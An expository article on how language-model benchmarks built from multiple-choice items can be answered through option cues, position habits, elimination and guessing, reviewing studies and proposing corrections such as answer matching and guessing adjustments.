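Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested models for answering habits with items that nobody can answer. They strung random words together to make 1,000 "questions" with four options each, and picked the keys at random. Each model was first given five similar items with their answers. When the researchers moved every key to the same position, in both the examples and the test items, some models scored above 95%, and none of the 13 averaged below 40%. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were following the examples. Scores fell sharply, in several cases almost to the chance level of 25%, when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option.

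A model can have a position habit without any examples to copy. Suppose it ignores what the options say and picks the four positions with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and *q*₄. If the key is in position 1, the model is right with probability *q*₁, if the key is in position 2, with probability *q*₂, and so on. The model always picks exactly one position, so

*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ = 1.

An evaluator can run the test four times, placing every item's key in the first position, then the second, and so on, and average the four accuracies. A model that ignores the content of the options will average 25%, however strongly it favors one position. A higher average means the content helps the model find the key, and a lower average means the content leads it away from the key.

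In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) derived this check and ran it on 400 legal items with Amazon's Nova Pro, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Model | Gap between best and worst position | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.180 | 1.085 | 0.271 (0.239–0.304) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.528 | 1.427 | 0.357 (0.325–0.389) |
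| GPT-5.6 | 0.085 | 2.009 | 0.502 (0.461–0.542) |

Sonnet was right 12.2% of the time when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, so its score on a test with a single answer arrangement would depend heavily on that arrangement. It also used the content of the options, since its accuracies across positions sum to well over the 100% expected from choosing by position alone. GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and used the content most. Nova Pro's result is consistent with chance.

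If the keys stay where the test writer put them, an evaluator can calculate the score a model would get from its position habit alone. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the shares of items with the key in each position, and *q*₁ to *q*₄ the shares of blind trials in which the model chooses each position. A model that ignores content then scores *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃ + *p*₄*q*₄ on average, which is 25% if the keys are spread evenly. In Ovcharov's items the key came first 29% of the time, and one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, chose the first option in 92% of blind trials. Its habit alone would give a score of 28.7%, and it scored 29.2%. Comparing that score with 25% would wrongly suggest that the model had found cues in the options.

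### A Ukrainian examination for judges

Ovcharov's items come from Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges, which published its questions for appellate court candidates, with the official keys, in July 2024. The bank contains 11,990 usable items with four options each. One asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The options are to exercise property rights in protected intellectual property, to dispose of a bank deposit made in their own name, to perform minor everyday transactions, and to perform various everyday transactions. The key, "minor everyday transactions", is a phrase from the Civil Code. The item writer made the last option by replacing the Ukrainian word for "minor" with a similar one that means "various". Someone who knows the code can recognise the genuine phrase without seeing the question.

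Simple cues were weak. Always choosing the longest option would score 27.8%, and always choosing the one with the most words would score 30.1%. Ovcharov also tested whether the item writers had copied keys from statutes and made up the distractors, by searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of items, exactly one option appeared word for word, and that option was the key 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov reports this as an accuracy of 12.8%, which is below chance, but that figure counts all the other items as wrong. Guessing at random on those would raise the score to about 33%, so the cue is more useful than it looks. But models do not seem to have relied on it. In a pilot sample, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 did somewhat better on items whose key was verbatim statute, Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse, and neither difference was statistically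 clear.

Other banks contain cues that are just as simple but harder for an item writer to notice. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, give the example of an item with the options "Paris", "Tallinn" and "Antananarivo". People write far more about Paris than about the other two, so if Paris is the key, its familiarity is a cue. To measure prevalence, the researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages related to an item's options and counted how many were closest to each option. In biopsychology, immunopharmacology and school science, keys were significantly more prevalent than distractors. Always picking the most prevalent option scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. The researchers chose items that test factual knowledge because they expected the effect to be strongest there, so the result may not carry over to items that require a derivation.

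### A filter that failed against stronger models

An obvious remedy is to remove the items that a model can answer without seeing the question. Ovcharov showed Haiku each item's options eight times, in shuffled order, and rejected the item if Haiku found the key at least five times. A model guessing at random would do that on only 2.7% of items. Haiku was right in 38.3% of all trials, and its successes were concentrated in certain items. It found the key all eight times on 1,419 items, where random guessing would produce fewer than one such item, and never on 3,517. This gave some reason to hope that removing the worst items would fix the item bank.

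Ovcharov kept 8,128 items, about two-thirds of the bank, and Haiku's blind accuracy on them was 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. The table compares several models' blind accuracy with the accuracy they would get from their preferences for certain answer positions alone.

| Model | Blind accuracy on the kept items | Expected from habit alone | Excess (points) |
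|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 (used for the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ovcharov tested eighteen models besides Haiku. The four at the top of the table had a substantial excess, and the other fourteen had at most 3.1 points. Haiku fell below chance because Ovcharov had removed the items on which its favourite option was usually the key, so its favourite was more often a distractor on those that remained.

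The filter did find flawed items. On a sample of the rejected items, eleven of the twelve models in the first round of tests scored between 51.8% and 78.9% blind. GPT-5.6 scored highest, and if it did equally well on all the rejected items, its blind accuracy on the whole bank would be about 60%. On that assumption, discarding a third of the bank lowered its blind accuracy by only about nine points. This kind of filter removes the items whose keys the filtering model can recognise, but a model that knows more law can recognise more keys. Across eleven models, those that did better with the question also tended to do better without it, though the two strongest models account for much of that pattern.

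This result comes from one item bank and one filtering model. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will pass, but did not test this. Adding GPT-5.6 as a filter would presumably have removed many of the items that Haiku let through.

### Was it memory?

The bank had been public for two years when Ovcharov ran the tests, so the strongest models may have seen the items and their keys in training. One of Ovcharov's two checks for this used GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the bank was published. Its excess was only 1.2 points. We would expect a small excess from GPT-4o if the strongest models had memorised the items, but it is a weaker model, so the small excess could also reflect lower ability.

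In the other, more direct check, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked models to reproduce it word for word, which nobody could do just by knowing the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that they had seen some of the material. But with the question hidden, they were no more likely to pick the correct answer on those items than on others. For Gemini the difference was −3 points, with an interval from −20 to +14, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Ovcharov reports no such test of GPT-5.6, the model with the largest excess.

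In Ovcharov's tests, rewording the prompt or relabelling the options changed blind accuracy by only a few points. Asking Sonnet to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% when it could see the question. When the question was hidden, its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be chance. This fits the idea that, without the question, the models recognised plausible law rather than reasoning their way to the correct answer.

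### Rewriting the distractors

If models reject distractors because they do not read like real law, a test writer could use real law as distractors. Ovcharov tried this by replacing the distractors with correct answers to other items from the same area of law, matched for type and length. Sonnet's blind accuracy on 197 items fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. Ovcharov had picked replacements that resembled the question, which made the three distractors resemble one another and left the key as the odd one out. Picking replacements that resembled the key instead reversed the problem but did not remove it.

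The experiment shows that a blind accuracy below 25% does not mean an item is clean, but Ovcharov goes too far in calling the rewritten items as exploitable as the originals. Ovcharov argues that someone who knew about the pattern could use it in reverse. But avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would give the right answer (100 − 16.8)/3 = 27.7% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that learned to look for the odd one out might do better, but Ovcharov does not report such a test.

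A model may guess answers more easily when it wrote the distractors. With the questions hidden, Sonnet scored 38.1% on 113 items whose distractors it had written, against 27.4% on the versions with human-written distractors. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but evaluators can easily avoid the risk by not using a model to write distractors for tests of models in its own family.

### Options that only point back to the stem

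Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both used the content of the options on the Ukrainian bank, but this did not help them on LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law examinations. Ovcharov tested them on its 1,655 four-option items, and both scored 22.8% with the question hidden. With the question shown, Sonnet scored 64.2% and GPT-5.6 scored 80.8%. In every item, the stem lists several numbered statements, and the options, none longer than 33 characters, are combinations such as "i and iii" or "none of the statements". Without the stem, the statements are missing, so a model cannot use legal knowledge to choose an option.

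The two banks differ in many ways besides the format of their options, but the explanation here hardly needs statistics, because a model cannot pick the option that sounds like good law when none of them contains anything about the subject. The format does have a drawback, as Tarrant and colleagues include combinations of answers among the flaws on their nursing checklist. The shortcut that these combinations allow requires the stem, so a test that hides the stem cannot detect it.

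### Working out the missing question

Critics of the blind test argue that it doesn't distinguish crude cues from real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). All twelve beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 of the models' written solutions to blind ARC items and classified the strategies.

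Some solutions used shallow cues. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But models also recalled relevant facts, rejected false statements and tried to work out the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model reasoned that only trees are renewable, guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource, and chose trees. When models guessed a question, it matched the real one in 83% of cases where they chose the correct answer and 9% of cases where they did not. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%. A model that works out the question and answers it has used much of the knowledge that the item was meant to test.

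It is less clear that the guessed question led to the answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked that the written reasoning fitted the models' choices and that it mentioned cues they had planted, such as a duplicated option. But a model that has already selected the right option can easily generate a question to fit it, and that question will often match the real one. In the tree example, the model first looked for the odd one out and then used the result to guess the question, so the same observation can be both a cue and an inference about the question.

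Memory is another possible explanation. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked twelve models to reconstruct 2,576 medical examination questions from their options alone, and the best model succeeded on 26.8%. They use reconstruction as a rough sign that a model has seen a question before, but accept that distinctive options may be enough to infer it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger regard a very similar ability as a reasoning skill. The models that reconstructed the most questions also gave the most correct answers, which would be expected whether they were remembering the questions or inferring them.

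### Counting only the wrong guesses

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), a larger group that included the same three researchers, turned their distinction into an auditing tool in *BenchMarker*. They had three strong models answer each item without seeing the question and guess what the question was. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the majority vote was correct and the guessed question did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items correctly without the question, but only 6% met both conditions. The best AI judge of whether the guessed and real questions matched agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

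The stricter figure is probably too low. Many TruthfulQA options are whole sentences that repeat the question, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine". A model can work out the question from such an option even if it chose the option for its style, and under the *BenchMarker* rule that choice would not count as a shortcut.

Style gives away many of the answers. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) pairs one true answer with one false one and keeps the two similar in format and length where possible. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested this two-option benchmark with a simple statistical classifier that used only six surface features of the answers, including word count, hedging and the number of negations. Without the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for chance. A quarter of the true answers began with a negation,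 compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing about 40% of the pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy to 52.2% and left the ranking of 14 models mostly unchanged. Ovcharov's result is a reason for caution here too, since a stronger model may still find cues outside the six features.

### Rankings and badly written items

*BenchMarker* also tested whether flawed items affect how models rank, using ten models and twelve benchmarks. Removing the items with shortcuts, as the paper defines them, did not change the order. Removing the items that broke at least two rules on the 19-rule checklist of Tarrant and colleagues moved some models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random also changed the order, but by less.

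An evaluator who only wants to know which model is best may therefore gain more from fixing unclear wording than from removing shortcuts. But the strict definition left few shortcut items to remove, and removing them lowered GPT-5's score only from 87.8% to 87.7%. Shortcuts can also make every score too high without changing the ranking, if they help all the models about equally.

Repairs can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, added distractors written by language models, and average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. The *BenchMarker* audit attributes part of the drop to faulty items. Its judges found implausible distractors in 17% of items, up from 7% in MMLU, and distractors that were actually correct in 22%, up from 10%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the new distractors is "does not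 change". A model that works out the answer must choose between these two equivalent options, and if it picks at random it is marked wrong half the time. The share of items with shortcuts stayed at 12%, so the extra distractors made the benchmark harder but no more resistant to this kind of guessing.

### Repairing an odd one out

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repaired one ARC item by hand. It asks which object would be most suitable for showing an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle.

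One item asks about an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The correct answer is a car engine, because it burns fuel. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question because the other three options belong in a kitchen, a difference that has nothing to do with chemistry. The writer could have caught this flaw by following the guidelines of Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, which recommend options with similar content.

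The researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove". They kept the stem and the distractors, and the chemistry stayed the same because a gas stove also burns fuel. When given only the new options, Gemini chose the glass bottle, explaining that the others were all used to heat or preserve things.

The key of any item must differ from the distractors in at least one way, since it answers the question and they do not. The writer cannot remove that difference but can make the other options stand out too. In the original item, the most obvious difference was between the car engine and everything else. In the repaired item, the gas stove is the only option that burns fuel, the refrigerator is the only one that cools things, the frying pan is the only piece of cookware and the bottle is the only container for liquids. Without the stem, it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

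One wrong answer from one model is weak evidence that the repair worked, since a model guessing at random would be wrong three times out of four. A proper test would use several models and shuffle the options. It would also check that the models do not all choose the glass bottle, because that would mean the cue had only moved to a distractor.

### How to interpret a blind accuracy

If a model's blind accuracy is clearly above chance after allowing for position habits, something in the options is helping it find the key. A stylistic cue, a recognised legal phrase, an inferred question and a memorised item can all produce the same score, so the score alone does not identify the cause. Whether it indicates a fault depends on what the item is meant to test. In the Ukrainian item about children's transactions, recognising the phrase is close to the intended skill if the item is meant to test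 knowledge of the Civil Code's wording, but it bypasses the intended reasoning if the item is meant to test whether a candidate can apply the code to a question.

High blind accuracy also does not prove that the model ignored the question when it was given. On the items that Ovcharov kept, GPT-5.6 scored about 51.5% without the question and 95.8% with it. Accuracy can be modeled as *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, where *r* is the share of items the model can really solve and *g* is its success rate on the rest. If *g* equals the blind accuracy, *r* is about 91%; if *g* is 25%, *r* is about 94%. The difference is small because the model gets so few items wrong. Sonnet scored 32.0% without the question and 74.0% with it, which gives an *r* of 62% instead of 65%.

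These estimates are rough. A model with too little legal knowledge to answer an item is probably also worse at recognising the key, which would make *g* lower than the blind accuracy. But a model given the stem can use it to help rule out some options, which would make *g* higher. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (2026) proposes a more direct measure, which scores how far the question shifts the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

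The most worrying pattern is a small gap between a model's scores with and without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found this on Super GPQA, which has graduate-level items and is the closest of their three benchmarks to expert evaluation. When they had to answer immediately, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored only a little higher with the question than without it, so most or all of their scores could have come from the options. Letting them reason first widened the gap noticeably.

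Blind accuracy at chance does not show that a question bank is free of shortcuts. Haiku's score on the filtered bank was not evidence of how well GPT-5.6 could do with the same options. Some shortcuts also require the stem, such as the parity argument in Khovanova's competition item. A model could fail the blind test on that item and still use parity to narrow the choice to two options once it saw the stem.

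## Eliminating options and working backwards from them

Once the stem is visible, it gives conditions that the answer must meet. A solver can then test each option against those conditions and pick the one that fits, instead of having to produce the answer as it would without options.

### What a solver can do with the options

*A tap fills a tank in p hours. A drain empties the full tank in q hours, where q is greater than p. How long does the empty tank take to fill with both open?* The options are (A) (*q* − *p*)/*pq*, (B) *pq*/(*p* − *q*), (C) *pq*/(*p* + *q*), (D) *p* + *q* and (E) *pq*/(*q* − *p*).

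| Check | Removes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A | It is a number per hour, and the item asks for hours |
| Sign | B | It is negative when *q* is greater than *p* |
| Size | C | It is less than *p*, but an open drain makes filling slower |
| Limiting case | D | If *q* is barely above *p*, the tank hardly ever fills, yet *p* + *q* stays near 2*p* |

Only E is left. The author presumably wanted the solver to see that the tap adds 1/*p* of a tank per hour and the drain removes 1/*q*, then subtract and invert the result. None of the four checks uses this method, and like Khovanova's elimination argument, they work only if one of the options is correct.

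Back-substitution means checking whether an option satisfies the problem's conditions. In *T* hours the tap delivers *T*/*p* tanks and the drain removes *T*/*q*, and the difference must be one tank. Option E gives *q*/(*q* − *p*) − *p*/(*q* − *p*) = 1, so it works. The check saves little work on this item, because writing down the condition is most of the problem. It saves far more when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. For example, a student asked to integrate a function can instead differentiate each option using only routine rules.

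A solver can also get a wrong result and choose the nearest option. If *p* is 3 and *q* is 6, the options in hours are −6, 2, 9 and 6, along with A's "1/6 per hour". The solver might reason that the tap needs 3 hours, that the drain removes half a tank in that time, that replacing this takes another 1.5 hours, and that replacing what drains meanwhile takes 0.75 more. Stopping there gives 5.25 hours. The corrections actually go on forever and bring the total to 6, but the solver still gets the mark because 6 is the option nearest to 5.25.

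Options also help a solver whose result is close to none of them, because the mismatch warns it of a mistake. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen expands reversibly at constant temperature. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose the entropy that the gas gains. Without options, the model Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, the change for the gas alone. That value is not among the ten options, so a model that saw them would have had a reason to reread the question. Chandak and colleagues found that every model they tested first solved the item as if it had no options, then tried again or went through the options one by one if its result matched none of them.

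### Measuring the gain

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in five formats. In four of them, the models saw the options alone, the question alone, the question with its options, or the question first and the options only after reasoning about it. In the fifth, "none of the above" replaced one option.

Let *A*_MC be a model's accuracy with the question and *k* options, and *A*_FT its accuracy when it writes a free answer. If it guessed at random wherever its free answer would have been wrong, it would score *A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k* with options. Raman and colleagues call the excess over this score exploitation:

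*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*.

For a model that scores 0.85 with four options and 0.60 without them, *E* = (0.85 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.15. Random guessing explains 10 of the 25 percentage points between the two scores, and something else about the options explains the other 15. In the earlier model of guessing, *r* is 0.60 and *g* is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, well above the 25% of a random pick.

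Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30–40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, because it scored 77.3% without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points. Choosing the option nearest to the wrong answer given without options explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning before answering) was right with options and wrong without them. Among other models, the share ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5 14B to 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

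Strict grading probably accounts for part of these gaps. Raman and colleagues rounded the answer key to as many decimal places as the model gave and required an exact match, so an error in the last digit made a free-response answer wrong. A model that makes the same error can still pick the right option when it only has to recognise it. Chandak and colleagues told their human graders to accept numerical answers within 1%.

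### Results from 2026

Several studies have since compared the two formats on newer models. The last column of the table gives *E*, calculated from their scores.

| Study and items | With options | Without | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal: medical examinations, mean of 12 models | 82.3% | 50.9% | 0.19 |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026): GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), mean of 11 models | 66% | 51% | 0.03 |
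| The same GPQA-Diamond items, best model | 91% | 77% | 0.08 |
| *ORQA* (2026): professional knowledge, six options, three leading models | 78–80% | 71–73% | about 0.02 |

Every score fell when the options were removed, but on GPQA-Diamond random guessing would account for most of the average drop. The medical drop is much larger, and elimination may not be the main reason for it. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question, including any that are unclear without them. If an item asks for the best next step in treating a patient, several steps may be reasonable, and the reader needs the options to know which ones the examiner wanted to compare. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, they lost more than half of their data.

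The gain also depends on the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports 86.9% accuracy on 850 news questions with options and 70–71% without. The gap was 22 points for GPT-4o mini, a weak model, and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. Options can even lower scores. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models did substantially better without options on puzzles about what characters believe, apparently because, when given options, they looked for ways to justify one instead of working through the story.

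### More distractors, or harder ones

Extra distractors lower the chance of a lucky guess, but each one also gives the solver another candidate to test and reject. Raman and colleagues compared MMLU with its ten-option successor MMLU-Pro and found that most models gained less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro, though two Mistral models gained more. Spelling distractors like the key does little to stop a solver who checks what the options mean. When *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested distractors spelled as much like the key as possible, accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 85.0%.

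In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) added plausible distractors without writing new ones. They took several questions on the same passage or topic, pooled all their options into one list, and asked the model to assign a different option to each question. Five four-option questions give 20 candidates, many of them written for a neighbouring question. On questions about long passages, the strongest of eleven models lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24. Models did at least as well as on the original items when the researchers filled the long list with answers to unrelated questions, so its length did not cause the drop.

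Eltahir and colleagues call the lost accuracy "elimination credit", meaning marks that models had earned by rejecting a question's own distractors. That reading is plausible but too narrow, because a model that had not relied on elimination can still lose the mark if it fails to choose between the key and a newly added option. The tests mostly ran with reasoning switched off, so they provide little evidence about models that can check 20 candidates at length. Pooling makes back-substitution on a quantitative item slower but no less reliable.

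### "None of the above" in place of the key

If the correct answer is missing and the last option is "none of the above", a solver can't find the answer by substitution and has to reject every other option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, made this change to MMLU items and tested 28 models. Accuracy typically fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best models at the time, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was much smaller in college mathematics (18%) and high-school mathematics (20%), where a model can calculate the result and see that it is not listed. Students also do worse on such items, with average scores dropping from 61% to 42% in a study that Tam and colleagues cite.

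Some of the difficulty is unrelated to the subject being tested. An earlier paper, *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), found that most of its models usually failed to choose "none of the above" when it was the key. Eltahir and colleagues found that the wording of the test matters a great deal. After they deleted the key, Qwen3-8B still chose a wrong option 98% of the time if only the instructions mentioned "none", and 46% of the time if "none" was a printed option. But the printed option also led models to reject 9–27% of the questions that did have an answer.

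"None of the above" causes a worse problem in items meant to test a derivation. If it replaces option E in the numerical version of the tank item, the solver who stopped at 5.25 hours finds no match, chooses "none of the above" and gets the mark. Any wrong result the author failed to anticipate now counts as correct. Raman and colleagues kept this from being the usual case by replacing the key in only one item out of *k* and a distractor in the rest. Their method reduced the advantage of reasoning models, but a correct "none" still doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

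### Showing the options last

Another fix is to let the model reason about the question alone, then show it the options and require a single letter as the answer. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a good guide to free-answer performance when the model does all its reasoning before seeing the options. They counted an item as correct if either the free answer or the chosen letter was right, because models sometimes worked out the answer and then picked the wrong letter. All but one of the models they could test this way did better in the ordinary multiple-choice format, even after allowing for what the models could get from the options alone.

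The method fails for models that always reason before they answer. When such a model is given the options, it reasons again and can eliminate options, substitute them into the problem, or correct its earlier result. In Raman and colleagues' tests, reasoning models did better with this second attempt than in the ordinary format. The Qwen3 models were an exception because their reasoning can be switched off for the last step.

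Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, ran three AI agents that search through videos on six benchmarks and hid the answer options until each agent had finished searching. In all 18 combinations, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than in the ordinary format. One agent scored 82.3% on questions about long videos with the options visible throughout, and 79.2% when it saw them only at the end. When a separate model matched the agent's free answers to the options, the score was 67.8%. The agent had gathered the same evidence in the last two cases, so most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing among the options, not from using them to guide the search. To remove that benefit, an evaluator has to score the answer the model gives before it sees the options.

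### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues have the model answer without seeing options, then have a second model decide whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. They call this answer matching. Because the second model has the reference answer, it does not have to solve the problem itself.

To test the method, they gave Qwen2.5 7B the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark where a rule-based program can reliably grade free-form answers. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's π = (*P*_o − *P*_e)/(1 − *P*_e), where *P*_o is the observed rate of agreement and *P*_e is the rate expected by chance. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate.

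| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging correctness without a reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The last figure means that success with options was a poor guide to whether the model could solve the same problem without them, not that multiple choice marks answers wrongly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them.

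MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond have many verbal answers that no simple program can grade, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses on each benchmark by hand. The best models used for matching agreed with the two graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. This result covers only questions that both graders considered specific and uniquely answerable, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond.

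Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, and less with some matchers, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to reconsider. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models also used fewer tokens without options, about 700 per question compared with 2,200 with them. However, the 2,200 figure includes an extra set of questions with long texts, and neither figure includes grading.

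A matching model can still make mistakes, and Chandak and colleagues did not test whether it would wrongly accept a vague answer or a list of several answers. The method also needs a reference that covers every correct answer. If an item asks for any graph with a certain property, checking the submitted graph for that property is easier than comparing it with every acceptable graph.

### The case for keeping the options

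The main advantage of multiple choice is that every evaluator gets the same score from the same responses. Piercy and colleagues had two AI judges compare free answers with the key, and the choice of judge changed accuracy by up to 11.9 points. Judges often agree much more closely. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two judges agreed on 96.6% of free answers, and the three judges in the news study produced almost identical averages. But an evaluator has to check the agreement between judges for each new set of items.

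Options may also do little harm if the purpose is to rank test takers. In a 2003 synthesis of studies of human examinees, the psychologist Michael Rodriguez found that scores with and without options correlated almost perfectly when the items had the same stems, after correction for measurement error. The correlation was lower when the stems differed. A high correlation shows that the two formats rank people in nearly the same order, but one format could still be easier, because adding 20 points to everyone's score on it would not change the correlation.

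The evidence is mixed on whether removing the options changes how models rank. Rankings were identical in the news study, and *ORQA* found the same order among its leading models in both formats. Chandak and colleagues found significant changes on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, with some models that did well on multiple choice dropping several places. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the average gap between a developer's small and large models was 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without.

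Elimination can also take knowledge, and Balepur and colleagues compare it to the informed guesses of students with partial knowledge. In the tank item, it takes good physical reasoning to see that a slow drain and a fast drain must give different answers, and an evaluator may want to test that reasoning.

The argument for options is weakest for quantitative items like this one. A program can compare a number or formula with the key, so grading is just as consistent without options. Removing them stops solvers from eliminating options or picking the nearest one, though they may still be able to guess the answer. If a verbal item makes no sense without its options, the author has to rewrite the question before removing them, or accept that the item tests the ability to choose between given answers.

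## Free answers that can be guessed

A solver can still guess the answer when an item has no options to eliminate. The stem shows what kind of quantity the answer is, and the solver may have learned which values are common for such quantities. An item's guess probability is the chance that the best available guess matches the key when the solver has not done the target reasoning. It depends on the probability of the most likely answer and hardly at all on the number of possible answers.

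### The likeliest answer

On the AIME every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a solver that picks uniformly at random is right once in 1,000 tries. Few solvers would guess like that. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, point out that many competition problems have simple answers such as 0 or 1, which a model can reach by guesswork. Suppose that a solver faces a counting problem and, from experience with similar ones, expects the following:

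| Answer | Probability of each value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0 | 8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 4, 8, 16 and the other powers of two up to 512 | 2% |
| Any of the remaining 989 numbers | about 0.06% |

These figures are invented and only illustrative. If they were accurate, the solver's best guess would be 1, which would be right 12% of the time, 120 times as often as a uniform random guess. Allowing answers up to 9,999 would make a uniform guess ten times less likely to be right but would barely affect the success rate of guessing 1.

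The stem can narrow the plausible answers much further. *Non-negative numbers x, y and z add up to 15. What is the greatest possible value of xy + yz + zx?* The crux is to show that no choice of numbers gives a larger value than the maximum found. A solver can skip it by noticing that the problem treats the three numbers alike and trying *x* = *y* = *z* = 5, which gives the correct answer, 75. If the author asks for the greatest value of *x*²*y* + *y*²*z* + *z*²*x* instead, the same guess gives 375, but the true maximum is 500, at *x* = 10, *y* = 5 and *z* = 0.

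Making the key look complicated does not solve this problem. If the three numbers add up to 15.37, the answer to the first version is 78.7456…, which nobody would guess outright. But a solver that guesses the numbers are equal can calculate it to any number of decimal places. The author therefore has to consider what a solver might guess at the crux as well as for the final answer.

### Correcting a score for guessing

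An evaluator who knows *g*, the success rate of a model's guesses, can rearrange the formula accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g* to find *r*, the share of items that the model truly solves:

*r* = (accuracy − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

A model that scores 30% when *g* is 0.05 has truly solved 0.25/0.95, or about 26.3%.

Test makers have long applied the same idea to multiple-choice tests, where it is called correction for guessing. With *k* options, the corrected score is the number of right answers minus 1/(*k* − 1) for each wrong answer. On a five-option test each wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, so a random guess adds nothing on average. The formula assumes that every wrong answer is a random guess among all *k* options. It deducts too little from examinees who eliminate some options before guessing, and too much from those misled by a good distractor. Free answers have no *k*, so the evaluator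 has to estimate *g* some other way.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that relates success on an item to the test taker's ability, gives each item its own allowance for guessing. In the three-parameter version, a test taker of ability *θ* answers correctly with probability

*P*(*θ*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

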